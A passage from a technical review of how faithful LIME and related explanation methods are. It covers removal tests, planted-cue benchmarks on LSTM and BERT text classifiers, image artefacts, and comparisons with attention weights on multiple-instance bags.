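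Burger warns against attributing the 90% to any single cause, because LIME's sampler differs from the reference in several ways at once: how widely it spreads samples, which population it imitates and whether it preserves the relationships between columns. The shuffled samples suggest that breaking those relationships explains little of the gap by itself, at least among similar records. The held-out people also resembled the reference sample, so the error measures how well each surrogate matches the forest's predictions for plausible neighbours. Finding out how the forest reacts to unusual people would require a different test.

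A different coefficient is also not necessarily wrong. If the forest responds to combinations of features, several linear surrogates can match it about equally well but rank the features differently, as the shuffled samples show. The larger error with LIME's own sampler, however, is evidence that its explanations described the forest's behaviour on similar people less well. The forest has no input-dependent weights, and this experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for text or tissue slides.

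### Why a stable explanation can still be unfaithful

The coefficients for the three-item bag use every possible input, so they don't depend on chance. But A's coefficient of +0.45 is still a misleading account of what A did in that bag.

Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the credible intervals around BayesLIME's coefficients shrink to zero, but the mismatch between the linear surrogate and the classifier remains. A very narrow interval therefore means only that LIME has found the best linear fit for its settings. DLIME, a variant that replaces the randomly perturbed copies of the input with a cluster of training records, returns the same explanation every time. Tan and colleagues note that this explanation may still be a poor local approximation, and Zhou and colleagues add that there may be few training records near the input.

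An unstable explanation isn't necessarily inaccurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to inspect. LIME's explanations were the least robust of the three but the most accurate. Repeated runs are still a useful check, because two contradictory explanations can't both be precise estimates of the result LIME would approach with more samples. Agreement between runs removes only that reason for doubt.

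### What the newer variants improve

Many recent variants keep LIME's general approach but change the surrogate or the samples. The table gives averages over each paper's datasets. The two stability measures differ, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Variant | What it changes | Fit (R²), LIME → variant | Stability, LIME → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDT-LIME | Surrogate is a neural decision tree | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.96 (similarity of coefficients between runs) |
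| ABLE | Samples are pairs on either side of the decision boundary | 0.50 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.92 (overlap of top five after a small input change) |
| CALIME | Samples respect causal links between features | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.88 → 0.44 (same measure as ABLE) |

**Neural decision trees.** NDT-LIME, from *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fits a decision tree to the perturbed inputs, makes its yes-or-no splits gradual and adjusts them by gradient descent. It fitted the classifier better than a linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. On California house prices, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.96. But its explanations were less stable on all eight, most clearly on handwritten digits, where the similarity between runs fell from 0.98 to 0.82. A flexible surrogate can fit the classifier more closely, but it can also fit the peculiarities of each random sample. The paper suggests that the extra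 variation could help users find a more insightful explanation, but a user who gets two different trees can't tell which is more insightful.

**Curved surrogates.** HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, combines two changes to LIME. It samples directly from a ball around the input, and its surrogate can bend because it adds up "hinge" terms, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. Its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but uses a linear surrogate, had 47% lower error than LIME, so the hinges removed about a third of the remaining error. The test points also came from the ball, which favors HF-LIME and LEMON because both learned from such points.

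A better-fitting surrogate doesn't necessarily give better feature importances. HF-LIME scores a feature by adding up the coefficients of its hinge terms, including terms that are zero at the explained input. Shrestha and colleagues call the method more stable because its error varies less from input to input. They did not test whether repeated runs give the same features.

**Adversarial pairs.** *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts from 150 points close to the input. It pushes each point just far enough to change the predicted class, then pushes it back across the boundary. The resulting pairs lie close to the decision boundary on either side, and a logistic regression fitted to them shows which features separate the classes there. This version needs the classifier's gradients. Another version, which needs only the classifier's outputs, averaged an R² of 0.83 and a stability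 of 0.90, the same stability as GLIME. GLIME's R² was no better than LIME's, as expected, since GLIME changes how fast the coefficients converge but not the values they converge to.

ABLE's gain in fit is partly due to how fit was scored. Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's neighbourhood was small, which made it easier for a linear model to fit. ABLE also describes the nearest part of the decision boundary, which can be some distance from an input that the classifier is confident about. ABLE's gain in stability was small and disappeared on some datasets.

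Unlike the other two, CALIME tries to make the inputs more natural. It infers from a reference dataset which features influence which others, then generates samples consistent with those links. Its fit was somewhat better than LIME's, but its top-five lists changed far more after a small change to the input, and each explanation took about a minute instead of a fraction of a second.

Two of the three networks in this comparison, TabNet and TabTransformer, use attention. LIME's average R² over the six datasets was 0.42 for the plain network, 0.66 for TabNet and 0.43 for TabTransformer, so attention did not make a network harder for LIME's linear surrogate to match. ABLE's scores, in the same order, were 0.97, 0.83 and 0.92.

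## How can faithfulness be tested, and how does LIME do when the answer is known?

Nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary trained network relies on. If LIME gives "dull" the largest coefficient in a film review and a gradient method ranks "plot" first, researchers have no record to check which is right. Most therefore measure something they expect to correlate with faithfulness, such as how fast the output falls when they remove the top-ranked words. Others build a classifier so that they know beforehand what it relies on, usually by planting a cue in its training data.

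When a single planted word decides a text's label, LIME almost always finds it, both in a recurrent network with attention and in the transformer BERT. It often misses one word of a two-word cue. It is unreliable on photographs with planted artefacts, and its accuracy on tabular data depends on the classifier and how the data are prepared.

The oldest check was to see whether the explanation highlights what a person would use. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains why this fails. The network may use different features than people do, in which case a viewer who sees the expected object highlighted wrongly concludes that the method works. Comparing heatmaps with boxes that people drew around the objects makes the check systematic, but it still measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

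More than 400 numerical scores have followed, according to a review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). The same paper cites several studies that tested the scores and found many popular ones unreliable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) also found no consensus on how to measure interpretability.

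### Removal tests

A removal test deletes or masks items in order of claimed importance and records the output. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input without its k top-ranked items. The *area over the perturbation curve* after K removals is

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ ( f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), summed over k = 0, 1, …, K

where f is the output for the predicted class. A high value means that the output fell quickly. Two related scores apply to an explanation that selects a set of items E:

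comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without E)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(E alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected items should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those items alone should support it.

In the three-item bag, the set containing only B has a comprehensiveness of 0.77 and a sufficiency of −1.80, both good scores. The set containing only A scores −0.30 and 0.20. The area over the curve is less well behaved:

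| Order of removal | Where the order comes from | Outputs after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC, first removal only | AOPC, all removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | Signed removal effects, or LIME at its default for images | 0.20, −0.57, −4.00, 0 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| A, B, C | Attention weights | 0.20, 0.50, −4.00, 0 | −0.15 | 1.03 |
| B, C, A | Removal effects by size, ignoring sign | 0.20, −0.57, 0, 0 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

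The attention order begins with an item whose removal raises the output, and it has the worst score after one removal. After three removals, its score is more than three times that of the order by size of effect. This difference comes entirely from one input, the bag that holds only C, where the output is −4. A bag this small may be unlike anything in the training data.

The test also has trouble with cues that can substitute for each other. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a classifier that responds if either of two features is present. When both are present, whichever is removed first appears useless because the other keeps the output high.

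How the researcher removes items matters as much as the order. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven explanation methods, though not LIME. They masked image patches, starting with the most important, and measured the area *under* the confidence curve, so lower is better. They repeated the test with four ways of masking. The table includes Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a late layer by their gradients, its variant HiResCAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients across layers.

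| Ranking of patches | Black patches | Darkest value in the image | White patches | Patches removed from the attention step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM scores slightly worse than a random ranking, and all methods score within 0.012 of each other. The black and white values were outside the range of any real scan, so the drop in confidence probably reflects how unusual the image looks more than the loss of evidence. Removing patches from the attention computation separated the methods far better, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice. The lead between the two best methods also changes with the masking, but their confidence intervals overlap, so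 this is weaker evidence than the results with black patches.

They also found that comparing attention with methods that explain a particular class can mislead. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage had therefore come from knowing which class to explain. That advantage is real for a clinician who asks why the network chose "malignant", but it isn't evidence that gradients trace the computation better. The study used one dataset and a network with an accuracy of only 0.57.

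Removal tests also favour LIME, because it fits its surrogate to masked copies of the input like those used in the test. A method based on small changes to the input measures something different, so it can score worse without being wrong. In the extreme case, a program that searched for the removal order that makes the classifier's score fall fastest would get the best result on every such test.

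Some scores, such as *faithfulness correlation*, use random sets of pixels instead of a ranking. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation, over many random sets, between the summed importance of the pixels in a set and the change in output when those pixels are replaced. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, computed it for 13 methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 photographs. LIME's average scores ranged from −0.038 to 0.014, and no method exceeded 0.085 on any network. The eleven methods that ran on every network did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

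These numbers are weak evidence about LIME. Each random set held 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and each correlation came from only 20 sets. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual photographs varied by about that much. The benchmark also discarded the signs of the importances, so it treated a region that LIME counted against the class as if it supported the class. On a second score, computed by masking pixels in steps, LIME got 0.097 on one network and −0.255 on another. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the usual form of faithfulness correlation can't rank methods.

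### Retraining and agreement between methods

*Remove-and-retrain* tries to avoid judging a network on inputs it never learned to handle. Researchers delete the top-ranked share t of every input in the training and test data, train a new network on what remains, and compute

drop(t) = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the retrained network

A larger drop counts in favour of the ranking. Poolpol and colleagues recount that when Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, several methods did little better than a random ranking.

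The retrained network has learned from inputs with gaps, but it is a different network from the original. Suppose the original relies only on feature x₁, and x₂ would allow the same accuracy. If an explanation correctly names x₁, the researcher deletes x₁, the new network learns x₂, and accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, who give this example, also point out that a gap can carry information. If someone cuts a dog out of a photograph along its outline, the shape of the hole still shows that there was a dog. A method that outlines objects precisely could therefore do badly on remove-and-retrain.

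An easier check is to compare explanation methods with one another. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 features by combining four tree-based learners and a neural network. The two methods shared 8 of their top 10 features, only somewhat more than the 6 or so that two random orderings of 17 features would share on average. Random orderings would share 8 or more about 5% of the time. For the eight shared features, Kendall's τ was 0.43 (p = 0.18), meaning the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order, when chance would give 14. Their top three had only one feature in common. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP.

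Part of the gap may arise simply because Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50. But a lender who has to give an applicant the main reason for a refusal would give a different reason depending on the method. Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two sets of scores to cancel out the quirks of each, but they concluded that averaging two conflicting rankings only produces a third that neither method supports.

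Methods that share an assumption can share an error, so agreement between two explanations shows less than disagreement, which at least rules out that both are the single right ranking. SHAP averages an item's effect over every order of adding the items to an empty bag. In the three-item bag, this gives A a score of +0.25, and LIME at its default for images gives A +0.32. Both methods present A as support for the positive verdict, although removing A from this bag raises the output. They agree because both give weight to the case in which A dilutes C when B is absent.

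### Planting a cue

Tests with a known answer avoid these problems if the researcher can be sure what the network uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that "the right answer" could mean either the features that determine the label or the features that influence the network. An explanation should reveal the features that influence the network, even when it is absurd for the network to rely on them.

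Adding a cue to the training data is therefore not enough, because the network may ignore it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and networks for which the relative importance of features was meant to be known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit features that matter little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues counter that a network may use either an object or its background when both match the label. They retrained a network on an earlier dataset of this type and found that it could classify accurately from either the foreground or the background alone, so neither was the only correct answer.

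They address this by keeping each original label with probability r, flipping it otherwise, and then adding a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

### Planted words

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts with a film review in which one gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to famous names could not have told from these results whether that was true.

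They planted artificial words in three datasets: short film reviews of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), film reviews about ten times as long, and comments from Wikipedia that people had marked as toxic or not. They used three kinds of cue:

- **One token.** A special token decides the label by its presence.
- **Token in context.** The special token decides the label only if a second special token is also present.
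- **Ordered pair.** Two special tokens appear together, and the one that comes first decides the label.

Bastings and colleagues made each dataset 20% larger by adding examples with a cue, and the rest of the data stayed real. For the two-token cues, they also put single cue tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token by itself did not predict the label.

They trained a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, much like the networks in the 2019 experiments, and a 12-layer version of BERT. On test sets where every example had a cue, the networks scored at least 99.7%. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% there, so only the cue could explain the success. Accuracy on ordinary reviews and comments fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

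The score is the fraction of top-ranked tokens that are cue tokens, looking at only the top token when the cue is a single token and the top two when it is a pair. For the results below, LIME uses 3,000 perturbed inputs and replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. "Gradient length" ignores signs, and "gradient × input" is the product described earlier.

| Data and cue | LSTM: LIME | LSTM: gradient length | LSTM: gradient × input | BERT: LIME | BERT: gradient length | BERT: gradient × input |
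|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, one token | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Short reviews, token in context | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Short reviews, ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Long reviews, one token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
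| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Comments, one token | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

LIME is the only one of these three methods that never does very badly. The length of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT but poor on most of the LSTM's cues, while gradient times input does well on several of the LSTM's cues but badly on BERT. LIME is therefore the safest choice when the network is unknown, but if BERT's gradients are available, gradient length works better and takes much less computation.

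A score near 0.5 on a two-token cue usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. For BERT and the token-in-context cue, finding both tokens meant reading an average of 77 tokens down LIME's ranking for a comment and 97 for a long review. When tokens were ranked by the length of the gradient, the top two were enough in both cases. A developer who read LIME's top ten words would often have seen only one of the two tokens, which predicts nothing by itself.

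One reason may be that, in LIME's limit for text, two words that decide the output only together each get about half the coefficient of a word that decides it alone, while the other words in the review influence the network as before. Sampling noise explains little of the loss, because going from 1,000 to 3,000 perturbed inputs barely changed the scores. But using only 100 lowered BERT's score for one token in comments from 1.00 to 0.67.

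The replacement for removed words sometimes made a larger difference. For BERT and the token in context in short reviews, LIME scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with BERT's own mask token and 0.63 when it deleted words. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the unknown-word token works better because, unlike the mask token, it appeared during training on the task. But for the LSTM and the same cue in comments, LIME scored 0.96 with deletion and 0.85 with the unknown-word token. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not replicate.

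The LSTM is the closest of these networks to a classifier with attention pooling, but its recurrent layer mixes neighbouring words before the attention step. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested the attention weights of a similar network on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over eleven training runs. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review were informative, one run attended exclusively to those articles, but this did not persist when the network was retrained. A reader of the heatmap would not have found the cue, but the weights do not prove that the network took its evidence from elsewhere,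 because information about an article may have passed to the words around it.

### Planted artefacts in images

Zhou, Booth and colleagues ran their main image test on photographs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random. They added one of five artefacts to the images of one class: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these, the researchers computed the share of importance that falls in the region where the artefact can appear:

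share = Σ |sᵢ| over that region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the importance of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region predicts the label.

None of the five methods, including LIME at its default settings, came close consistently. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, placing 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The other 31% went to parts that couldn't help. The results also depended strongly on the artefact, so a developer who doesn't know the artefact can't tell whether a given heatmap comes from a good case or a bad one.

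LIME has particular difficulty when a network relies on the absence of a feature. For example, a network can label an image negative because it has no watermark. Masking superpixels can hide a watermark but will hardly ever add one. Consistent with this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They also warn that LIME's segmentation may miss a faint artefact. If the noise or colour shift doesn't form its own superpixel, no coefficient can isolate it.

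These networks were ordinary convolutional networks without input-dependent aggregation weights. The difficulty with absence and the dependence on segmentation come from how LIME perturbs images, so they should also occur in networks with attention.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these experiments, the researcher knew the cue and explained inputs that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations without this advantage. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if every such rate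 was below 10%.

They asked three things of each explanation method:

- Does it highlight the cue in a reliant network, on images that contain the cue?
- On images *without* the cue, do the explanations of a reliant network look different from those of a normal one?
- Does it leave the cue alone when the network ignores it?

The four gradient methods could find the tag and the stripes when the images contained them, but were less effective at finding the blur. When the images lacked the cue, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. The gradient methods also tended to highlight the cue in networks that did not use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

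Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, but the second question is hard for LIME because it assigns coefficients only to parts of the current input. If an X-ray has no hospital tag, the explanation can't include the tag. Blur is also a difficult cue for LIME. Filling a superpixel with its average colour removes all detail, much as an extreme blur would, so masking a blurred background may leave the cue in place.

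*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. It compares explanations from networks with and without the cue. A developer with one suspect network has no cue-free version for comparison, so a measurable difference does not guarantee that anyone would notice the problem.

### Classifiers with a known formula

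Some classifiers are simple enough that the right answer can be read from their equations, as in the 2016 test in which LIME had to recover up to ten words. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* uses the logarithm of the odds between two classes. For logistic regression this is a linear function of the features, and for naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, it is

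log odds = constant + Σ log( P(xᵢ given class 1) / P(xᵢ given class 2) )

In both cases each feature contributes exactly one term, so explanations can be checked against those terms. The paper applies LIME and SHAP to the log odds instead of the probability, so that the curve of the probability function doesn't distort the comparison. No method was best throughout. For logistic regression the results depended heavily on how the data had been normalised, and for naive Bayes a third method, Local Permutation Importance, did best.

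*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of tabular data, reports better results for LIME, at least for logistic regression. On records of German loan applicants, LIME scored between 0.84 and 0.995 on six measures of agreement with the model's coefficients, while SHAP scored between 0 and 0.51. On synthetic data, LIME's scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.97 and SHAP's from 0.18 to 0.87.

SHAP's low scores are partly due to how it defines a feature's contribution. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies the feature's coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so income contributes zero for an applicant with an average income, however large the coefficient is. Two further scores, which perturb features and measure the change in the prediction, were almost the same for LIME and SHAP, even though the two methods differed greatly in their agreement with the formula.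 On the German data, LIME scored 0.035 and 0.026, and SHAP scored 0.040 and 0.026.

Logistic regression is a favourable test for LIME because its log odds have the same linear form as LIME's surrogate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a less favourable test, in which the researcher writes the classifier as a set of rules. They also propose a way to establish the true importance of features for trained networks. They build on a set of computer-generated birds made of parts such as wings and beaks, which researchers can redraw without a part and leave no hole in the image. The true importance of a part is how much the network's output changes when it is removed. They extend the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

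Because the redrawn images have no holes, this answer key avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. In the three-item bag, LIME's positive coefficient for A would count as an error. The key suits a user who wants to know what each part did in this input, but it still has the weakness with interchangeable cues. If a bird's wings and beak each identify the species, removing only one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. LIME would score worse for giving both a positive coefficient, even though most people would find that more informative.

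### Are planted cues too artificial?

Results from planted cues may not carry over to other cases, because a planted cue is stronger and simpler than most of what networks learn by themselves. Real networks do pick up such cues, however, which partly eases this concern. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Their two-token cues imitate this case, since "3" alone does not make a review negative and the order of the words matters. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use LIME.

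The remaining difference is that a planted cue decides the label completely, while an ordinary prediction may rest on dozens of words that each matter a little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested some intermediate cases by raising r from 0.5 to 1, which made the birds themselves more informative. They calculated from Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, that the artefact should get at least 1.5 − r of the importance in a near-perfect network, or at least 80% at r = 0.7. Its share may therefore fall as r rises. SHAP showed this decline for watermarks, but no method showed it for the other artefacts.

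This makes failures more informative than successes. A method that misses a cue on which a network depends entirely deserves little trust when the evidence is weak and scattered. LIME scores perfectly on single words, but one strong item acting alone is the case that suits a linear surrogate best, so these scores don't show that LIME ranks twenty weak words correctly. The networks in these experiments are also small by the standards of 2026.

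Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that before explaining a classifier, developers train a copy that is forced to use a known feature of the kind they are worried about, then check whether their explanation method finds it. For a tissue classifier, this could mean adding marker ink to the slides of one class. If LIME can't find the ink in the copy, then its failure to find ink in the real classifier isn't evidence that the real classifier ignores ink.

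## Is LIME more faithful than reading the weights?

Perturbation methods usually rank the items in a bag better than attention weights do, largely because they show which class each item supports. The evidence for LIME itself is weaker. On tissue slides with thousands of patches, researchers have mostly tested a much simpler perturbation method, and on a set of smaller colon tissue images, plain LIME barely beat attention.

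Bags suit this comparison because, if a network accepts bags of any size, researchers can remove an item without putting a grey square or mask token in its place. Some datasets also have human labels for individual items, so researchers can check a ranking against those labels instead of against another ranking.

Earlier comparisons on text had neither advantage. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues explained a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. LIME matched the words people had marked as decisive better than thresholded attention did, but attention was orders of magnitude faster. Agreement with people's choices measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared LIME, attention and several other methods on two kinds of text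 network. They found that the methods mostly disagreed with one another, and concluded that rank correlation between methods doesn't measure their quality.

### Labelled bags

Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, asked which items in a bag are key and which class each of them supports. They had item labels for three datasets:

- **Photographs (SIVAL).** Each photograph shows an object, such as a cola can, and is cut into about 30 segments described by colour and texture. There are twelve object classes and one class for everything else.
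- **Digit bags.** Each bag holds about 30 handwritten digits. Bags with an 8 but no 9 form class 1, bags with a 9 but no 8 form class 2, bags with both digits form class 3, and all the rest are class 0.
- **Colon tissue.** Each microscope image is cut into 264 patches on average and is positive if it contains at least one nucleus from the epithelium, the tissue's lining.

They trained four kinds of network on each dataset, ten times each. The first used attention pooling, the second took the mean or maximum of the item representations, the third scored each item separately and pooled the scores, and the fourth was a graph network that linked all the items.

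Early and colleagues tested three simple perturbation methods. *Single* runs the classifier on a bag that holds only one item and takes the output as that item's score. *One Removed* uses the removal effect as the score, and *Combined* takes the mean of the two scores. They also adapted LIME and SHAP to delete items from the bag instead of masking them. For LIME, they set the kernel width so that a subset with half the items had a sample weight of 0.5.

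Their variant of LIME, MILLI, changes how subsets are drawn and weighted. In ordinary LIME, a subset's sample weight depends only on how many items are missing, although losing ten background patches may matter less than losing one key patch. MILLI first ranks the items by their Single scores and gives each rank its own probability of being kept. A subset's sample weight is the average of its items' probabilities. Two parameters determine how large the subsets tend to be and whether they favour high- or low-ranked items.

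To score a ranking for a given class, Early and colleagues used

score = Σ rel(i)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ 1/log₂(i + 1), summed over the first n places

where rel(i) is 1 if the item in place i supports the class, −1 if it counts against the class and 0 if it is neutral. A perfect ranking scores 1. With n = 2, a supporting item followed by a neutral one scores 0.61, and a supporting item followed by a refuting one scores only 0.23.

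These are the results for the network with attention pooling:

| Method | Photographs | Digit bags | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Combined | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

Attention scores lowest on every dataset, but no perturbation method is best on all of them. On colon tissue, plain LIME scored 0.716 with random subsets and 0.701 with the subsets to which its kernel gives the most weight. The standard error was up to 0.02, so these scores are hard to distinguish from attention's 0.692.

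The labels show what determines the correct answer, which may differ from what the network relies on. In photographs of cola cans, MILLI also highlighted red areas in the background, and Early and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on the colour red. If so, MILLI scored lower for correctly identifying what the network used. This mismatch is less of a concern for the digit bags, where the network was 97% accurate and could hardly have achieved that without using the 8s and 9s. Its accuracy was lower on the photographs (81%) and the tissue (83%).

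### Why the best method changes with the data

In the digit bags, an item's effect on the class depends on the other items. An 8 by itself makes a class 1 bag, so Single scores it near zero for class 3, which needs an 8 and a 9. Single also can't show that an 8 counts against class 2, because its score is a probability and can't be negative. If a bag contains two 8s and a 9, deleting either 8 changes nothing, so One Removed makes both 8s look irrelevant.

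MILLI avoids both problems by testing an item in many different subsets. With the settings used for the digits, it kept an average of 16 of about 30 items. By its formula, the item with the highest Single score stayed in only about 5% of the subsets and the lowest-ranked item in about 93%. Most subsets therefore lacked most of the key digits, which made the effect of adding an 8 easy to see. In the network that averages representations, MILLI scored 0.947 on the digits, while plain LIME scored 0.828 with random subsets and 0.760 with nearly complete ones.

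The tissue images have no such interactions, since one epithelial nucleus is enough, but they have many more key items. Key items make up about 8% of a digit bag, 15% of a photograph and 27% of a tissue image, which means two or three digits in a bag of 30 but more than 70 patches in an image with 264. If LIME keeps each item with probability one half, roughly one in five digit subsets contains no key digit, whereas nearly every subset of a positive tissue image contains dozens of key patches. The output for the tissue image therefore hardly changes from one subset to the next, and the regression has little variation to explain.

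Very small subsets solve this problem. Single uses one patch at a time, and MILLI's settings for tissue kept an average of two. SHAP also scored well (0.846) when it used the subsets its formula weights most heavily, which include bags of one patch. With random subsets, it scored 0.717, about the same as LIME. LIME's poor result on tissue is therefore due more to the subsets it draws than to its linear surrogate.

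MILLI had an advantage over plain LIME because Early and colleagues searched for MILLI's best pair of parameters on each of these three datasets but set LIME's kernel width by a fixed rule. Someone with no labelled items would have to tune MILLI on something else, such as a removal test.

### How much of attention's deficit is a missing sign?

Early and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which a score of zero means no better than a random order. Attention scored 0.005 on the photographs and 0.002 on the digit bags, while MILLI scored 0.307 and 0.181. On the digit bags, attention scored near zero because the test was averaged over all four classes and attention gives the same order for each. The four probabilities always add up to one, so the changes caused by a removal cancel out in the average. Any ranking that ignores the class would get the same result, however well it picked out the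 key digits.

Chraki and colleagues separately scored how well a ranking finds the items that support the label and how well it finds the items that count against it, then averaged the two scores. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 100 when every item of the kind sought ranks above all others. They used the four-class digit bags and a second task, "adjacent pairs", in which a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

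| Explanation | Digit bags: supporting items | Digit bags: both kinds | Adjacent pairs: supporting items | Adjacent pairs: both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Attention, standard network | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Single, standard network | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Attention, CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

The standard attention network classified the digit bags almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.1 out of 100, but its attention scored only 53.1 on finding both supporting and refuting items. On supporting items alone, attention and Single are about one point apart, so almost all of the gap between them comes from the refuting items. On those, attention's score works out to about 19, below the 32 of a random order.

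Attention falls below chance because the test derives two rankings from one list of weights. Chraki and colleagues treated the items with the least attention as the evidence against the label. But a network that has to tell 8s from 9s will attend to both and ignore the 1s and 7s, so reversing its attention puts the irrelevant digits first. On these bags, the heatmap is a good guide to which items matter, but it doesn't show whether they count for or against the label.

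Direction matters even more in a task from *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024), where a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. On the score for both kinds of item, converted to the same scale, attention got 45, Single got 89 and a random order got 42. Single got only 73 on adjacent pairs, where attention got 61, because it gives a digit the same score in every bag, although a 3 helps in that task only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4.

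### Training attention to show both sides

CAR-MIL tries to supply the missing direction during training. It adds a second attention module to the usual one, and both use the same item representations and the same classification step. Training minimises

classification loss + α × separation loss + λ × distance between the two sets of attention scores

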